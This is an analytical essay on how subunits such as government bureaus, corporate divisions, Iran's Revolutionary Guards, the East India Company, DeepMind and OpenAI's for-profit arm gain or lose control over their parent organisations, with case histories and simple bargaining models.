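Suppose an agency spends 100 a year and the government stops its grant until it obeys. With no other income, the agency has to give in or close. But if it earns 70 from fees, it can continue most of its work, and savings of 60 would cover the missing 30 for two years. By then, the ministers who stopped the grant may be out of office.

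A unit's own money does not help it much if its staff side with the government. A unit that chooses, trains and promotes its own recruits can expect more loyalty, because a young officer whose next promotion depends on his colonel has a good reason to follow the colonel against a minister. The Kwantung Army's plotters had loyal colleagues but relied on supplies from Japan.

It takes much longer for a unit to fill the parent's top posts. Suppose each holder of a senior post chooses his successor. Holders from elsewhere pick someone from the unit with probability *a*, and the unit's alumni do so with probability *b*. If the alumni now hold a share *s* of the posts, their expected share in the next round is

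$$s' = a(1-s) + bs$$

which eventually settles at *a* / (1 + *a* − *b*). The table starts with alumni in 10 percent of the posts and sets *a* at 10 percent.

| Chance that an alumnus picks another alumnus (*b*) | Share after three rounds | Share after ten rounds | Eventual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 16% | 17% | 17% |
| 70% | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 30% | 46% | 50% |

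Even a strong preference for old colleagues takes effect slowly. If people stay in a post for five years, ten rounds take 50 years. The top row also describes a parent whose owners make the appointments themselves and don't favour the unit's alumni.

### How Pinchot won the forests

Some American government bureaus protected themselves with outside allies instead of outside income. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy*, Carpenter (2001) compared the Agriculture Department, the Post Office and the Interior Department between the 1860s and the 1920s, using more than 50,000 pages of documents and data on over 7,000 civil servants. He calls an agency autonomous when its officials do what they want and politicians defer to them, even though the politicians would prefer something else. Autonomy in this sense goes beyond running one's own affairs and is close to de facto control.

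Carpenter argues that an agency needs a reputation for providing something politicians can't get elsewhere, and support from groups that don't all belong to one party, class or region. For example, a bureau that only farmers support is in trouble when the farmers' party loses an election.

He opens with Gifford Pinchot, the chief forester in the Agriculture Department. The Interior Department held the national forest reserves, and Pinchot wanted them moved to his department so he could restrict grazing and charge people for using the land. In 1903 Joseph Cannon, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, attacked the plan on the House floor and called Pinchot's bureau a "cheat and a fraud".

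Pinchot publicised the bureau's work and enlisted his friends in scientific and professional circles, until much of the press believed that nobody else knew as much about forests. He also recruited supporters who had little else in common, including women's clubs, the Sierra Club, western ranchers and the National Board of Trade. Some members of the House public lands committee who had voted with Cannon in 1903 changed sides. In 1905 Congress moved the reserves to the Agriculture Department.

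Pinchot then charged loggers, miners and ranchers fees that Congress had not foreseen when it passed the 1905 act. His office mailed more than nine million circulars a year. One politician complained that "Pinchot reverses the proceeding" by which Congress usually finds out what the people want and legislates accordingly.

The transfer is weak evidence of control, because Cannon was only one member of Congress and Pinchot persuaded a majority to vote for it. The fees are stronger evidence, though they concerned forests Congress had put in Pinchot's care. Carpenter's claim that Congress could do little but watch seems too strong. In 1907 Congress barred the president from creating new reserves in six western states, and in 1910 President Taft dismissed Pinchot.

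Pinchot wasn't the only official to do this. Harvey Wiley, the Agriculture Department's chief chemist, campaigned for twenty years for a food and drug law. He and his colleagues wrote the act that Congress passed in 1906, with more than a hundred organisations behind them. At the Post Office, officials policed obscene mail with the support of moral reformers. When President Theodore Roosevelt and Republicans in Congress tried to turn that power against their political opponents, the officials refused.

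### Why the Interior Department failed

The Interior Department seemed to have better prospects than the other two. It managed huge areas of public land and paid billions of dollars in pensions to Civil War veterans, so people in every state benefited from its work. The Reclamation Act of 1902 also gave it more than $100 million to spend at its discretion on developing dry land in the West.

In practice, the Interior Department's pension officials did what congressional Republicans and the main veterans' organisation wanted. The department's Reclamation Service had its own development money, which gave it a chance to build a reputation, but it squandered the money within about ten years. Congress then imposed outside review on every project and tight control over spending, which left the service with less freedom than before.

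Carpenter also doubts that merit hiring was enough to give officials aims of their own. Those aims developed agency by agency, often because officials hired through their agency's own networks. Hiring this way is a more modest version of a unit training its own recruits.

One weakness of Carpenter's explanation is that an agency's reputation is hard to measure separately from its victories. He replies in part that strong reputations rested on real ability, which a historian can look for in an agency's staff and records. He also studied only three departments, and other scholars interpret the same events differently. *State building through reputation building* (Carpenter, 2000), an article on the Post Office, argued that new postal programmes began in the department and not in Congress. The political scientist Samuel Kernell, who gives more weight to party coalitions, disputed this account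 in 2001, and Carpenter published a reply.

### The rise of finance executives

Unlike Pinchot, who influenced Congress from below, former members of a company department can rise to make the decisions themselves. In *The Intraorganizational Power Struggle* (1987), the sociologist Neil Fligstein recorded which part of the business the presidents of the 100 largest non-financial American corporations had come from, at roughly ten-year intervals from 1919 to 1979. Early in the century, most were founders or had risen through manufacturing. Sales and marketing executives gained ground in the middle decades, and from the 1950s more and more presidents came from finance.

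Fligstein then used statistical models to see which firms chose finance presidents, and he explains the choice by firms' strategies, antitrust law and imitation. In 1950 Congress made it harder for companies to buy their competitors or suppliers, so a large firm that wanted to grow by acquisition had to look at unrelated industries. A steel expert can't easily judge a film studio, but a finance executive can compare it with a steel mill by rate of return. Finance executives could therefore claim to solve the firm's most important problem, much as marketing managers did in the factories that Lucas surveyed. Once some firms had chosen finance presidents, others in similar positions copied them.

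The business historian Alfred Chandler offered the main rival explanation. According to Zorn and Dobbin (2015), Chandler thought conglomerates (companies that own many unrelated businesses) developed because they worked well, while Fligstein thought they resulted from a power struggle between groups of managers. If Chandler is right, finance executives rose because firms needed their skills, and no department seized control.

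Both accounts predict more finance presidents in diversified firms, so the overall trend can't show which is right. *The spread of the multidivisional form among large firms, 1919–1979* (Fligstein, 2000) is more informative. It examined when companies reorganised into separate divisions under a head office. Firms were more likely to do so if they sold several kinds of product, as Chandler had argued, but also if their president came from sales or finance, or if other firms in the industry had already reorganised. The president's background may not have caused the reorganisation, because a board that already wanted to reorganise may have picked a president who agreed.

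Finance executives' way of judging a business spread to the top, but none of this shows that finance departments controlled their companies. Their way of thinking could spread without any department getting its way in a dispute. A president who used to run the finance department can also give it orders, and may spot its wrong forecasts more easily than anyone else.

### J. Aron and Goldman Sachs

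Goldman Sachs bought J. Aron & Company, a commodities trading firm, in 1981. According to *The J. Aron Takeover of Goldman Sachs* (2012), Goldman's bankers showed their new colleagues little respect for years, and J. Aron's staff had to ride in separate lifts. Three decades later, J. Aron's alumni ran the bank. Lloyd Blankfein, the chief executive, had started there as a gold salesman a few months after the purchase, and Gary Cohn, the president and chief operating officer, had also begun his Goldman career at J. Aron. In September 2012 Goldman named a third alumnus, Harvey Schwartz, as its next chief financial officer.

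Blankfein writes in his memoir *Streetwise*, in an extract published by Scroll.in, that the J. Aron unit earned a third or more of Goldman's profits in 1991, 1992 and 1993. He says currency and commodities trading brought in nearer 20 percent at most other investment banks. Goldman made $2.3 billion before tax in 1993, so a third would be almost $770 million. Blankfein helped run the business and has an interest in its reputation, so his figures are best treated as his own estimate.

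Profits alone might explain who got the top jobs. If Goldman had filled the three posts independently, choosing from each business in proportion to its profits, and J. Aron had earned a third of those profits, the chance of picking three J. Aron alumni would have been 1 in 27. If half of the suitable candidates had worked there, the chance would have been 1 in 8. But the choices were not independent, because executives who have worked together know each other's abilities and may also favour each other. People also notice such patterns only after they appear, which makes coincidences look more suspicious than they are.

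Trading had also outgrown the bank's traditional business. In 2004, trading and Goldman's own investments earned $5.04 billion before tax, more than 12 times as much as investment banking, according to Financial Advisor's *Succeeding Blankfein at Goldman May Be Hurdle Too High for Cohn*. A board that simply wanted people with experience of the main source of profit would have looked for traders.

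The argument for capture is that the alumni changed how Goldman did business. Commodity dealers often treat the same company as both a client and a competitor. Three former employees told Financial Advisor that Blankfein, Cohn and their colleagues spread this approach to other trading businesses as they rose. Another Financial Advisor article, *Secret Goldman Team Sidesteps Volcker After Blankfein Vow*, cites a book by former employee Lisa Endlich, who wrote that J. Aron risked the bank's capital purely to earn high returns.

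However, Goldman already had people who bet the firm's own money. Robert Rubin led a team that bet it on takeovers in the 1980s, and according to Goldman Sachs, he was also the management committee member responsible for J. Aron. Blankfein and Schwartz both joined J. Aron after Goldman bought it, Schwartz as late as 1997. The unit had also changed from avoiding risk to seeking it. So Goldman's leaders had many years to shape J. Aron before its alumni led Goldman.

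Someone outside the group also held the chief financial officer's post for most of Blankfein's time in charge. David Viniar, who held it until January 2013, had begun in investment banking, as Treasury & Risk's *Goldman Sachs Names New CFO* (2012) notes. When Goldman Sachs announced that Schwartz would succeed him, Blankfein praised Schwartz's judgment and deep experience of several kinds of risk. This praise is weak evidence, because a company would say the same about any appointee and both men were J. Aron alumni. But there is no sign that Goldman's partners or directors wanted other leaders and had to give way, so promotion from a very profitable business seems the better explanation for the group's rise.

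### The Revolutionary Guards' income

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps meets more of the conditions for this kind of control than any of the American examples. Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini founded it after the 1979 revolution as a force separate from the regular army. It answers to the supreme leader, the cleric who ranks above the elected president.

Before the war that began in 2026, the International Institute for Strategic Studies estimated that the Guards had about 190,000 active personnel, less than half of the roughly 420,000 in the regular armed forces. Losses in the war make the current numbers uncertain.

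The Guards also own businesses on a scale that few armies can match. Drawing on official statements and public records, the Reuters story *IRGC business empire benefits from lifted sanctions* (Jerusalem Post, 2026) reports that their engineering arm, Khatam al-Anbia, oversees hundreds of affiliated companies. These work mainly on infrastructure and energy projects, but also in telecommunications, car making, tourism and logistics.

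The Guards publish no accounts, so any figure for their total income or share of the economy is a guess. Four senior Iranian sources told Reuters that the Guards were well placed to capture much of the money that any lifting of sanctions would bring in. The Guards had also profited from the sanctions by building networks of middlemen and front companies to export oil.

Some of the trade attributed to the Guards belongs to the wider state. Reuters' *How Iran’s hidden web of military agencies is slipping hardware* (2026) used bank, company and shipping records to identify more than 5,000 military agencies, which had imported at least $2 billion of equipment since January 2025. All share the defence ministry's address, and only some have ties to the Guards. The records are good evidence of how Iran's military gets its supplies, but the $2 billion is the whole network's spending, not the Guards'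 income.

### Former Guards in office

American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on 28 February 2026. Ten days later, the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, elected his son Mojtaba. According to *The Militant Republic of Iran* (Sleiman, 2026), four men reportedly pressed assembly members to choose Mojtaba, in some cases by threatening them and their families. The four included Ahmad Vahidi, who commands the Guards, and Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, a former Guards commander who is now the speaker of parliament.

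In March an Israeli strike killed Ali Larijani, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council. El País' *Radiografía del poder hoy en Irán* (2026) reports that a senior Guards officer, Mohammad Bagher Zolghadr, replaced him and that President Masoud Pezeshkian merely signed the appointment. The newspaper describes the Guards' dominance as decades in the making, which fits the slow growth in the earlier table. But the war also opened many posts at once, and the Guards had experienced people ready to fill them.

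Iran International's *IRGC takes de facto control of Iran government amid deepening power struggle* (2026) gives the most specific report of a dispute. Unnamed sources told this London-based opposition channel that Vahidi rejected all of Pezeshkian's candidates for intelligence minister and insisted that the Guards choose people for every sensitive post during the war. If true, this meets most of the test for de facto control over the president. But the president had never had full control over this appointment, because supreme leaders traditionally approved the choice of intelligence minister.

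Later appointments went well beyond defence. In August Mojtaba Khamenei named Mohsen Rezaei, who had commanded the Guards from 1981 to 1997, as his representative on the security council, and Pezeshkian then made Rezaei its secretary. Stephen (2026) reports in *Iran's quiet power shift* that by the end of November Rezaei had appointed officials to cover the economy, energy, infrastructure, food security and social affairs. Stephen adds that one of them had also served in Pezeshkian's interior ministry, so the appointments may have been meant partly to improve coordination.

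The Yeshiva World's *SHADOW GOVERNMENT* describes the appointments as a parallel government, but also reports that no minister had formally lost any powers and that Pezeshkian had not publicly objected. The president formally chairs the council, but its decisions take effect only when the supreme leader signs them.

It is much less clear whether the Guards control the supreme leader. i24NEWS's *IRGC consolidates decision-making power while new supreme leader takes back seat* relays a Reuters report from about two months after his election, in which three people familiar with internal discussions said he mostly endorsed what the Guards and the security council had agreed. Yet in August he reshuffled the top security team himself, according to Al-Monitor's *'More confrontational'* (2026), which also notes that he had not appeared in public and that his influence was uncertain. Several of the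 men who gained had helped put him in power, and outsiders cannot tell whether he was rewarding allies or approving a list they gave him.

By late November 2026, there was fairly strong evidence that men from the Guards had taken over much of the president's role. But there was no documented case of the Guards making Mojtaba Khamenei accept a decision he opposed.

### When alumni and income stop helping

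Former members may stop acting for their old unit. Rezaei gave up command of the Guards in 1997 and later served as a vice-president for the economy, so by 2026 he had been a politician for far longer than he had been their commander. El País describes rival circles among the men close to the Guards, so these men can't all be carrying out one plan.

A new post also changes what a person gains from helping old colleagues. Suppose a project would raise a division's profit by 10 but reduce the rest of the company's by 15. The head of the division favours the project if his bonus depends on the division's results. If he becomes chief executive and his bonus depends on the whole company's results, the project would reduce his bonus.

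Finance presidents even gave up the strategy that had helped bring them to power. Zorn and Dobbin describe how a wave of hostile takeovers broke up undervalued conglomerates. Finance managers responded by telling firms to concentrate on the businesses they knew best. In *The circulation of corporate control*, Ocasio and Kim (1999) studied new chief executives at large American manufacturers from 1981 to 1992. They treat each succession as both a contest for the job and an ideological struggle. On this view, no department can count on keeping the top post, because when the firm's problems change, rival departments have a new argument for taking it.

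A parent can also stop a subunit from supplying its leaders by choosing people from elsewhere. David Solomon, a veteran dealmaker, became Goldman's chief executive in 2018. Trusted Insight's *Goldman commodities trading desk is minting billions again* (2022) reports that the colleagues he promoted worried about how much capital the commodities business used and how little revenue it earned. J. Aron's alumni had previously run the bank, but this did not protect their old business from scrutiny.

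A unit that loses income can still become stronger relative to its parent if the parent loses a larger share of its own. The American blockade has severely restricted Iran's oil exports, which hurts the government and probably the Guards too. If, for example, the Guards' income falls from 40 to 20 while the government's falls from 100 to 40, the Guards are poorer, but their income has gone from two fifths of the government's to half. Clingendael's *The wartime economic takeover of the Iranian state* (2026) predicts that the war will make Iran more dependent on the Guards, because they are well placed to dominate reconstruction and their skill at evading sanctions is more valuable.

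The parent gains more control over a subunit when the subunit runs short of money and the parent does not. This happened to the East India Company when it had to ask the British government for a loan.

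## How parents take control back

Attaching conditions to money is one of the milder measures a parent can use against a subunit that has become too independent. In 1773 Parliament lent the East India Company £1.4 million and imposed new rules on how the Company governed its territory in India. The harshest measure is abolition, which Britain did not use until 1858.

### From audit to abolition

| Measure | What it weakens | What it costs the parent |
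|---|---|---|
| Audit | The unit's advantage in information | Time, and some of the unit's initiative |
| Budget control | The unit's own income | Slower decisions, many of them about things the parent can't judge well |
| Rotation of staff | Loyalty to the unit, and its supply of leaders | Experience |
| A rival unit | The unit's monopoly of knowledge and skill | Paying twice for similar work |
| A new charter | Guaranteed seats, vetoes and legal powers | A political or legal fight, and often compensation |
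| Merger | The unit's separate staff, budget and plans | Disruption, and new posts for the unit's leaders |
| Abolition | All of these | The unit's work, unless someone else can do it |

The harsher measures aren't always more effective threats. In the earlier bargaining example, a company keeps 40 a year from a product that only one unit can maintain, so it would lose all 40 if it closed the unit. The staff know this, so they can ignore a threat of closure more safely than a threat to cut their travel budget.

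A rival supplier makes the harsher threats believable. The same company kept 75 a year once a second supplier was ready to take over. It would therefore gain from paying up to 35 a year to keep such a supplier on standby, even if that supplier never did any work.

Staff rotation takes effect slowly. If a parent replaces a randomly chosen quarter of a unit's staff each year, about 42 percent of the original staff remain after three years. The newcomers expect to move on, so they have less reason to put the unit's interests first, but they also know less about its work.

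None of these measures directly stops a unit from acting first. Budget control comes closest, because a unit without money can't commit its parent to much. Rotating staff may also help by breaking up groups of plotters. Ishiwara and Itagaki served together on the Kwantung Army's staff for more than two years before they seized Mukden.

### The East India Company

The East India Company was a private trading business with a royal charter from 1600. In 1765 the Mughal emperor gave it the right to collect the taxes of Bengal, which made it a government as well. The British state is the parent in this case because it had granted the charter and could change the Company's powers by law, although it wasn't a shareholder.

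The East India Company had many supporters in Parliament. In the late eighteenth century, a few dozen of the 558 members of the House of Commons were Company directors or had returned from India with fortunes. More than a hundred members are included if everyone who held Company stock is counted, although those with small holdings might not have cared much about the Company's independence.

In 1783 Charles James Fox, a leading minister, proposed to hand the East India Company's government of India to commissioners named by Parliament. The Company fought the bill, but the Commons passed it by 208 votes to 102. By Penrose's formula, even 60 members of the Commons voting together would win more than 99 percent of the time, but the formula assumes that the other 498 vote at random, and in 1783 they didn't. The bill failed in the House of Lords, by 95 to 76, after King George III let peers know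 that he would regard anyone who voted for it as an enemy.

The Company's friends couldn't win the Commons vote, and the king's intervention probably mattered more than their influence in the Lords. Parliament took away the Company's powers in stages, beginning ten years before Fox's bill.

| Act | What the Company lost | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1773 | The right to govern Bengal unsupervised. The Act named a governor-general and four councillors, and directors had to show ministers their letters from India about government and revenue | Its trade monopoly and most of the administration |
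| 1784 | The final say on government, war and revenue in India, which went to a Board of Control made up of ministers and other privy councillors | Its trade and most appointments |
| 1813 | Its monopoly of trade with India | Its monopolies of the China trade and of tea |
| 1833 | All its commercial business | The administration of India, and a 10.5 percent dividend paid from Indian taxes |
| 1858 | Its territory, government and army | Its stock and dividend, until 1874 |

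These Acts roughly follow the order of the milder measures in the earlier list. The Act of 1773 gave ministers information, and the Act of 1784 gave them the right to act on it. The Acts of 1813 and 1833 removed the Company's commercial income. The Act of 1853 opened Indian civil service jobs to competitive examination, so directors could no longer fill them with their own nominees.

This took 85 years partly because many politicians feared that a minister who controlled appointments in India could buy support in Parliament. The directors filled thousands of well-paid posts there. The same fear was a main objection to Fox's bill, and the Act that Prime Minister William Pitt passed a year later left most appointments with the directors.

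The Company was also hard to replace. By the early nineteenth century it had around 200,000 soldiers and an experienced civil service, while the government in London had no administration ready to run India. Ministers also had financial reasons for caution, because the Company paid large customs duties on tea and had agreed in 1767 to pay the state £400,000 a year. If the Company had failed when it ran short of cash in 1772, it would have hurt the Treasury as well as the shareholders.

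The charter's renewal schedule slowed Parliament further. From 1793 it renewed the Company's rights for 20 years at a time. It could have changed them at any time, but many members regarded chartered rights as a form of property, so Parliament made the big changes in 1813 and 1833, when the charter was due to expire.

The Company probably resisted less strongly than the 85 years suggest, because after 1784 ministers could get much of what they wanted by ordering the Company to do it. Abolition would have brought them more work and little extra control. That changed in 1857, when much of the Company's Bengal army rebelled. The philosopher John Stuart Mill, a senior Company official, drafted a petition against abolition, but Parliament went ahead. Most of the Company's administrators carried on under the Crown, so the government kept much of their experience.

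The milder measures failed most clearly against unauthorised conquest. The Act of 1784 called schemes of conquest in India "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation". Yet between 1798 and 1805 the governor-general, Richard Wellesley, conquered or annexed huge areas, against the wishes of directors who worried about the Company's debts. London replaced him, but Britain kept most of the land. Ministers supervised the Company and had chosen Wellesley themselves, but this didn't solve the problem of controlling a man several months away by sea.

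### Resistance to subsidiaries' initiatives

Company headquarters can often stop a subsidiary's initiatives without changing its legal position. Birkinshaw and Ridderstråle (1999), in *Fighting the corporate immune system*, examined 44 initiatives by managers of Canadian subsidiaries, including ones that failed. They called the forces inside a company that resist such initiatives the "corporate immune system". *The diffusion of management ideas within the MNC* describes this idea as dominant in research on how headquarters react to their subsidiaries.

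Some of the 44 initiatives began with an opportunity inside the company, and managers took these through the usual channels. Others began with an opportunity in the outside market. Managers of the most successful of these typically found allies outside the company early on, and faced the resistance at headquarters only once the venture was fairly well established. This approach resembles Pinchot's campaign for the forests and is also partly a fait accompli.

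MIT Sloan Management Review's *Subsidiary Initiatives to Develop New Markets* describes a case in which headquarters gave way. The Scottish factory of NCR, an American maker of business machines, had shrunk from 6,500 employees in 1969 to 770 in 1980, and its new manager, Jim Adamson, had instructions to turn it round or close it. A group at headquarters in Dayton, Ohio, was officially responsible for developing new cash machines. Adamson cooperated with that group while privately funding his own research. By 1984 the factory's machines had 20 percent of the world market, and in 1985 headquarters gave the factory responsibility for the whole cash machine business.

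By the earlier test, this is close to a single instance of control, because a small unit won a dispute about something outside its remit. But the opposition came mainly from the Dayton developers, who stood to lose their work. NCR's top managers may have been glad to back the winner. The factory gained control of one product line, and there is no sign in the story that it decided what NCR did elsewhere.

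Volvo Bus, a Swedish manufacturer, reacted differently when its Indian subsidiary tried to introduce a cheaper bus. Schweizer and Lagerström (2020) followed the attempt over several years in *“Wag the Dog” initiatives and the corporate immune system*. They use "wag the dog" for an initiative that threatens to change the whole company by challenging its established ideas about its business. They argue that such initiatives provoke resistance regardless of how promising they are or how much freedom and standing the subsidiary has.

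If headquarters considers the idea important, its managers first try to fit it into their existing way of doing things, which probably won't work. Their failure weakens the resistance for a while and gives the original proposal another chance. In a second paper on the same case, Schweizer, Lagerström and Jakobsson (2019) found that the resistance took the form of political intervention or a lack of resources and support. Over time, the company moved away from the cheaper bus.

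Headquarters may not need to reject a proposal, because a project without engineers or money will usually fail anyway. This makes it hard for a subsidiary to steer its parent through proposals, even when it knows the local market better. But the parent may also deny a good idea the resources it needs. Schweizer and colleagues consider success in the cheaper part of the Indian market essential for multinationals.

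### Audi and Lamborghini

A parent that regains control may not keep it. *The Dynamics of Organizational Autonomy* (Dattée, Arrègle and colleagues, 2022) covers Lamborghini, the sports car maker, during its first 21 years under Audi. Lamborghini's autonomy fell until 2007, rose until 2015, fell until 2019 and then began to rise again.

Lamborghini was losing money when Audi bought it in 1998, and Audi's managers had a low opinion of how it worked. They imposed Audi's procedures and sent in their own people, one of whom recalled his instructions as "You are going there to adapt Lamborghini to Audi". Lamborghini also had to use parts and suppliers from Audi's group, which made its cars cheaper to develop and more reliable. It sold 16,200 Gallardos between 2003 and 2011, compared with about 10,000 cars of all models in the previous 40 years.

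This success prompted the first reversal. Audi's managers thought better of Lamborghini, while Lamborghini's managers worried that their cars were becoming too much like Audis. In 2007, Lamborghini's managers asked to build the next flagship on a design of their own. Lawton, Angwin and colleagues (2024) report in *Autonomy as a Strategic Dial* that Audi managers who served as Lamborghini directors helped make the case to Audi's board. Posting loyal people to a unit can therefore backfire if they come to share its views.

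The new car, the Aventador, also succeeded, and Lamborghini grew. It then planned a sport utility vehicle, the Urus, that would double the company's size. Audi's managers doubted that Lamborghini could handle this alone and tightened control again. One Lamborghini director said that the bigger a unit gets, "the more the group starts looking at you". Audi also had Lamborghini's engineers train Audi staff to make carbon-fibre parts, so the group depended less on Lamborghini for that skill. By the end of 2019, after two more successful models, Lamborghini had persuaded Audi and Volkswagen to give it more freedom over its future cars.

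Dattée and colleagues explain the swings with a model in which each side's success gives the other a reason to push back. Using the parent's resources improves the unit's results, which earns it more freedom. That freedom lets the unit develop new skills and grow, but its growth worries the parent, which takes back control and copies some of the skills. The unit then becomes less distinctive, and its managers ask for freedom again.

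They call the range in which this can go on the "harmonic domain". Outside it, the parent absorbs the unit completely or the two separate. They couldn't say where its limits lie, because they studied only one case. The model also isn't meant for conglomerates that treat their units purely as investments, or for parents that intend from the start to absorb a unit.

Throughout these swings, Audi and Lamborghini argued mostly about Lamborghini's own cars. Audi adopted some of Lamborghini's techniques, but by choice. The model therefore explains changes in a subsidiary's autonomy, but not in its influence over the parent.

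### DeepMind loses independence and gains influence

Google bought the London AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, for $400 million according to Sifted, a news site about European start-ups. DeepMind then operated largely independently while using Google's money and hardware. Its leaders wanted a legal structure that would protect this independence. According to *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021), they proposed options including a partial spin-out and a structure like those of non-profit groups.

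Google's parent, Alphabet, ended the talks with DeepMind in April 2021. An ethics board staffed mostly by Google executives was to review DeepMind's work. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder, was the keenest to press Google for an ethics and safety board, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong forum discussion of Sebastian Mallaby's biography of DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis. Suleyman had announced in 2019 that he was leaving DeepMind for a policy job at Google.

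DeepMind's leaders had little bargaining power. Their research needed expensive computers that Google supplied, and Google had a second large AI laboratory, Google Brain. Google DeepMind credits Brain with advances in robotics, image generation and speech, so Google could have continued a good deal of AI research without DeepMind.

Two years later Google merged DeepMind and Brain into Google DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) describes the merger as an effort to avoid falling behind in the AI race. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Google needed its researchers to produce competitive products quickly.

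The merger ended DeepMind's separate existence, but it gave DeepMind's leaders authority over Brain's staff and a much larger role in Google's products. TBPN Digest's *Sebastian Mallaby on 'The Infinity Machine'* (2026) reports that Hassabis introduced DeepMind's "strike teams", which moved researchers onto shared code with a defined goal, and credits them with helping Google's Gemini models overtake OpenAI's on benchmarks. The source summarises an interview with Hassabis's biographer, so it is better evidence of how he ran the laboratory than of why Gemini improved.

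Folding a unit into the parent can therefore increase the influence of the unit's leaders. The merger also left Google without a second laboratory of that size, the equivalent of the standby supplier in the bargaining example. This may have made Hassabis and his colleagues harder to replace than they were in 2021.

But this is not evidence that DeepMind controlled Google. In their clearest dispute on record, Google refused to grant DeepMind legal independence. By 2023 the two also agreed on more. A few months after ChatGPT took off, Hassabis told Mallaby "This is wartime", which suggests he shared Google's sense of urgency. Google may have chosen him because he was the best person for a job it wanted done.

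### Why the cases can't show how common capture is

Writers on business and history tend to pick cases in which a subunit defied its parent. The Kwantung Army's seizure of Manchuria is famous because a small force made its government go along with it. Histories would rarely mention an army that asked for permission and accepted a refusal.

Capture can look common even when it is rare, because historians write about a larger share of captures than of other cases. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 subunits gain control of their parents, and historians write about 8 of those 10 but only 20 of the other 990. A reader who collects every published case finds 8 captures among 28 and might conclude that the chance of capture is nearly 30 percent, when it is 1 percent.

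Routine takeovers by the parent attract much less attention. Lawton and colleagues mention two more Google acquisitions, the smart home company Nest and the navigation app Waze, which had considerable freedom for years before Google or Alphabet merged them into larger operations. Both get only a few sentences because the article is about Lamborghini, chosen as an extreme example of a failing firm that recovered and kept its identity.

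The dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023 is well known partly because it was reversed within days. Few people remember boards that removed a manager without trouble. Anderson's data on territorial expansion similarly leave out most of the conquests that governments refused.

Including failures helps, as Birkinshaw and Ridderstråle did with their 44 initiatives. But they studied managers who had already tried something, so their study doesn't show how many subsidiaries never challenged headquarters. To estimate how often subunits gain control over their parents' decisions, a researcher would need to select a large number of subunits before knowing how any turned out, follow them for decades and record who won each dispute.

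## OpenAI's nonprofit parent and its for-profit subsidiary

In November 2023, the nonprofit board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive of its subsidiary, then reinstated him five days later. Disputes between a parent and its subunit seldom take place in public, as this one did.

### The 2019 structure

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The research needed more money than donors would give, so in 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investment and offer staff a share of the profits. OpenAI's *Our structure* states that the nonprofit has always governed and controlled this subsidiary.

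The nonprofit had strong formal authority over the subsidiary. Its directors controlled the subsidiary's management and had to put the mission before investors' returns. The first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and profits above the caps belonged to the nonprofit. Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2025 and reportedly had a claim to about 49 percent of the profits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. But Microsoft had no seat on the nonprofit's board in November 2023.

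Nearly all the staff, revenue and outside investment were in the subsidiary, and Microsoft supplied its computing power. The nonprofit consisted of little more than its six directors. Three of them worked at OpenAI: Sam Altman (chief executive), Greg Brockman (president) and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist). The other three, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, were outsiders.

### From the dismissal to the reversal

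On Friday 17 November 2023, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed him from the board. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the dismissal only minutes before the public did. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that evening. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

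On Saturday, investors pressed the board to take Altman back. The staff also had money at stake, because they had been about to sell some of their shares to a group led by the investment firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The sale was unlikely to go ahead if the company collapsed.

Altman came to the office on Sunday to discuss returning, but the talks failed. That night the board replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Around midnight Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft.

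On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. Microsoft had assured the employees that it had jobs for all of them. By that evening, more than 700 of about 770 had signed, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in Altman's dismissal.

The directors resumed negotiations on Tuesday, and late that night OpenAI announced an agreement in principle. By Wednesday 22 November, Altman was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Altman and Brockman did not regain their board seats, and Altman agreed to an internal investigation. The share sale went ahead a few months later.

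### Why the board gave way

The directors had the legal right to refuse, but they gave way because more than nine in ten employees had threatened to leave together. The staff could do so almost immediately, and the nonprofit could not replace them. In the earlier example, by contrast, the company could replace the unit's 50 engineers one at a time.

Microsoft's offer made the threat much stronger. In the earlier bargaining example, raising the staff's outside offer from 20 to 80 would increase their share from 60 to 90 and leave the company with 10.

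The offer also made refusal worse for the board's own aims. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told managers that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". Suppose the directors valued Altman's return at 4 and a collapse that scattered the staff among many employers at 5. They would let the company collapse. But if the whole staff moved to Microsoft, the same research would continue without nonprofit oversight. The directors might have valued that outcome at 0, in which case they would prefer Altman's return.

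Nobody knows how many employees would have left. Signing the letter carried little risk once most colleagues had signed, and refusing might have looked disloyal. But the board could not test the threat without risking the whole company.

The other mechanisms contributed much less to the reversal. Managers knew more than the directors, and Toner later said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. This advantage may have let Altman decide a good deal before November 2023, but it doesn't explain why the board reinstated him.

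The subsidiary's leaders also had half the votes on the parent's board. If Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had voted together, the three outsiders would not have had a majority for the dismissal, so Sutskever's vote decided the matter on Friday. When he changed sides on Monday, the other three directors could still outvote him, but they gave way.

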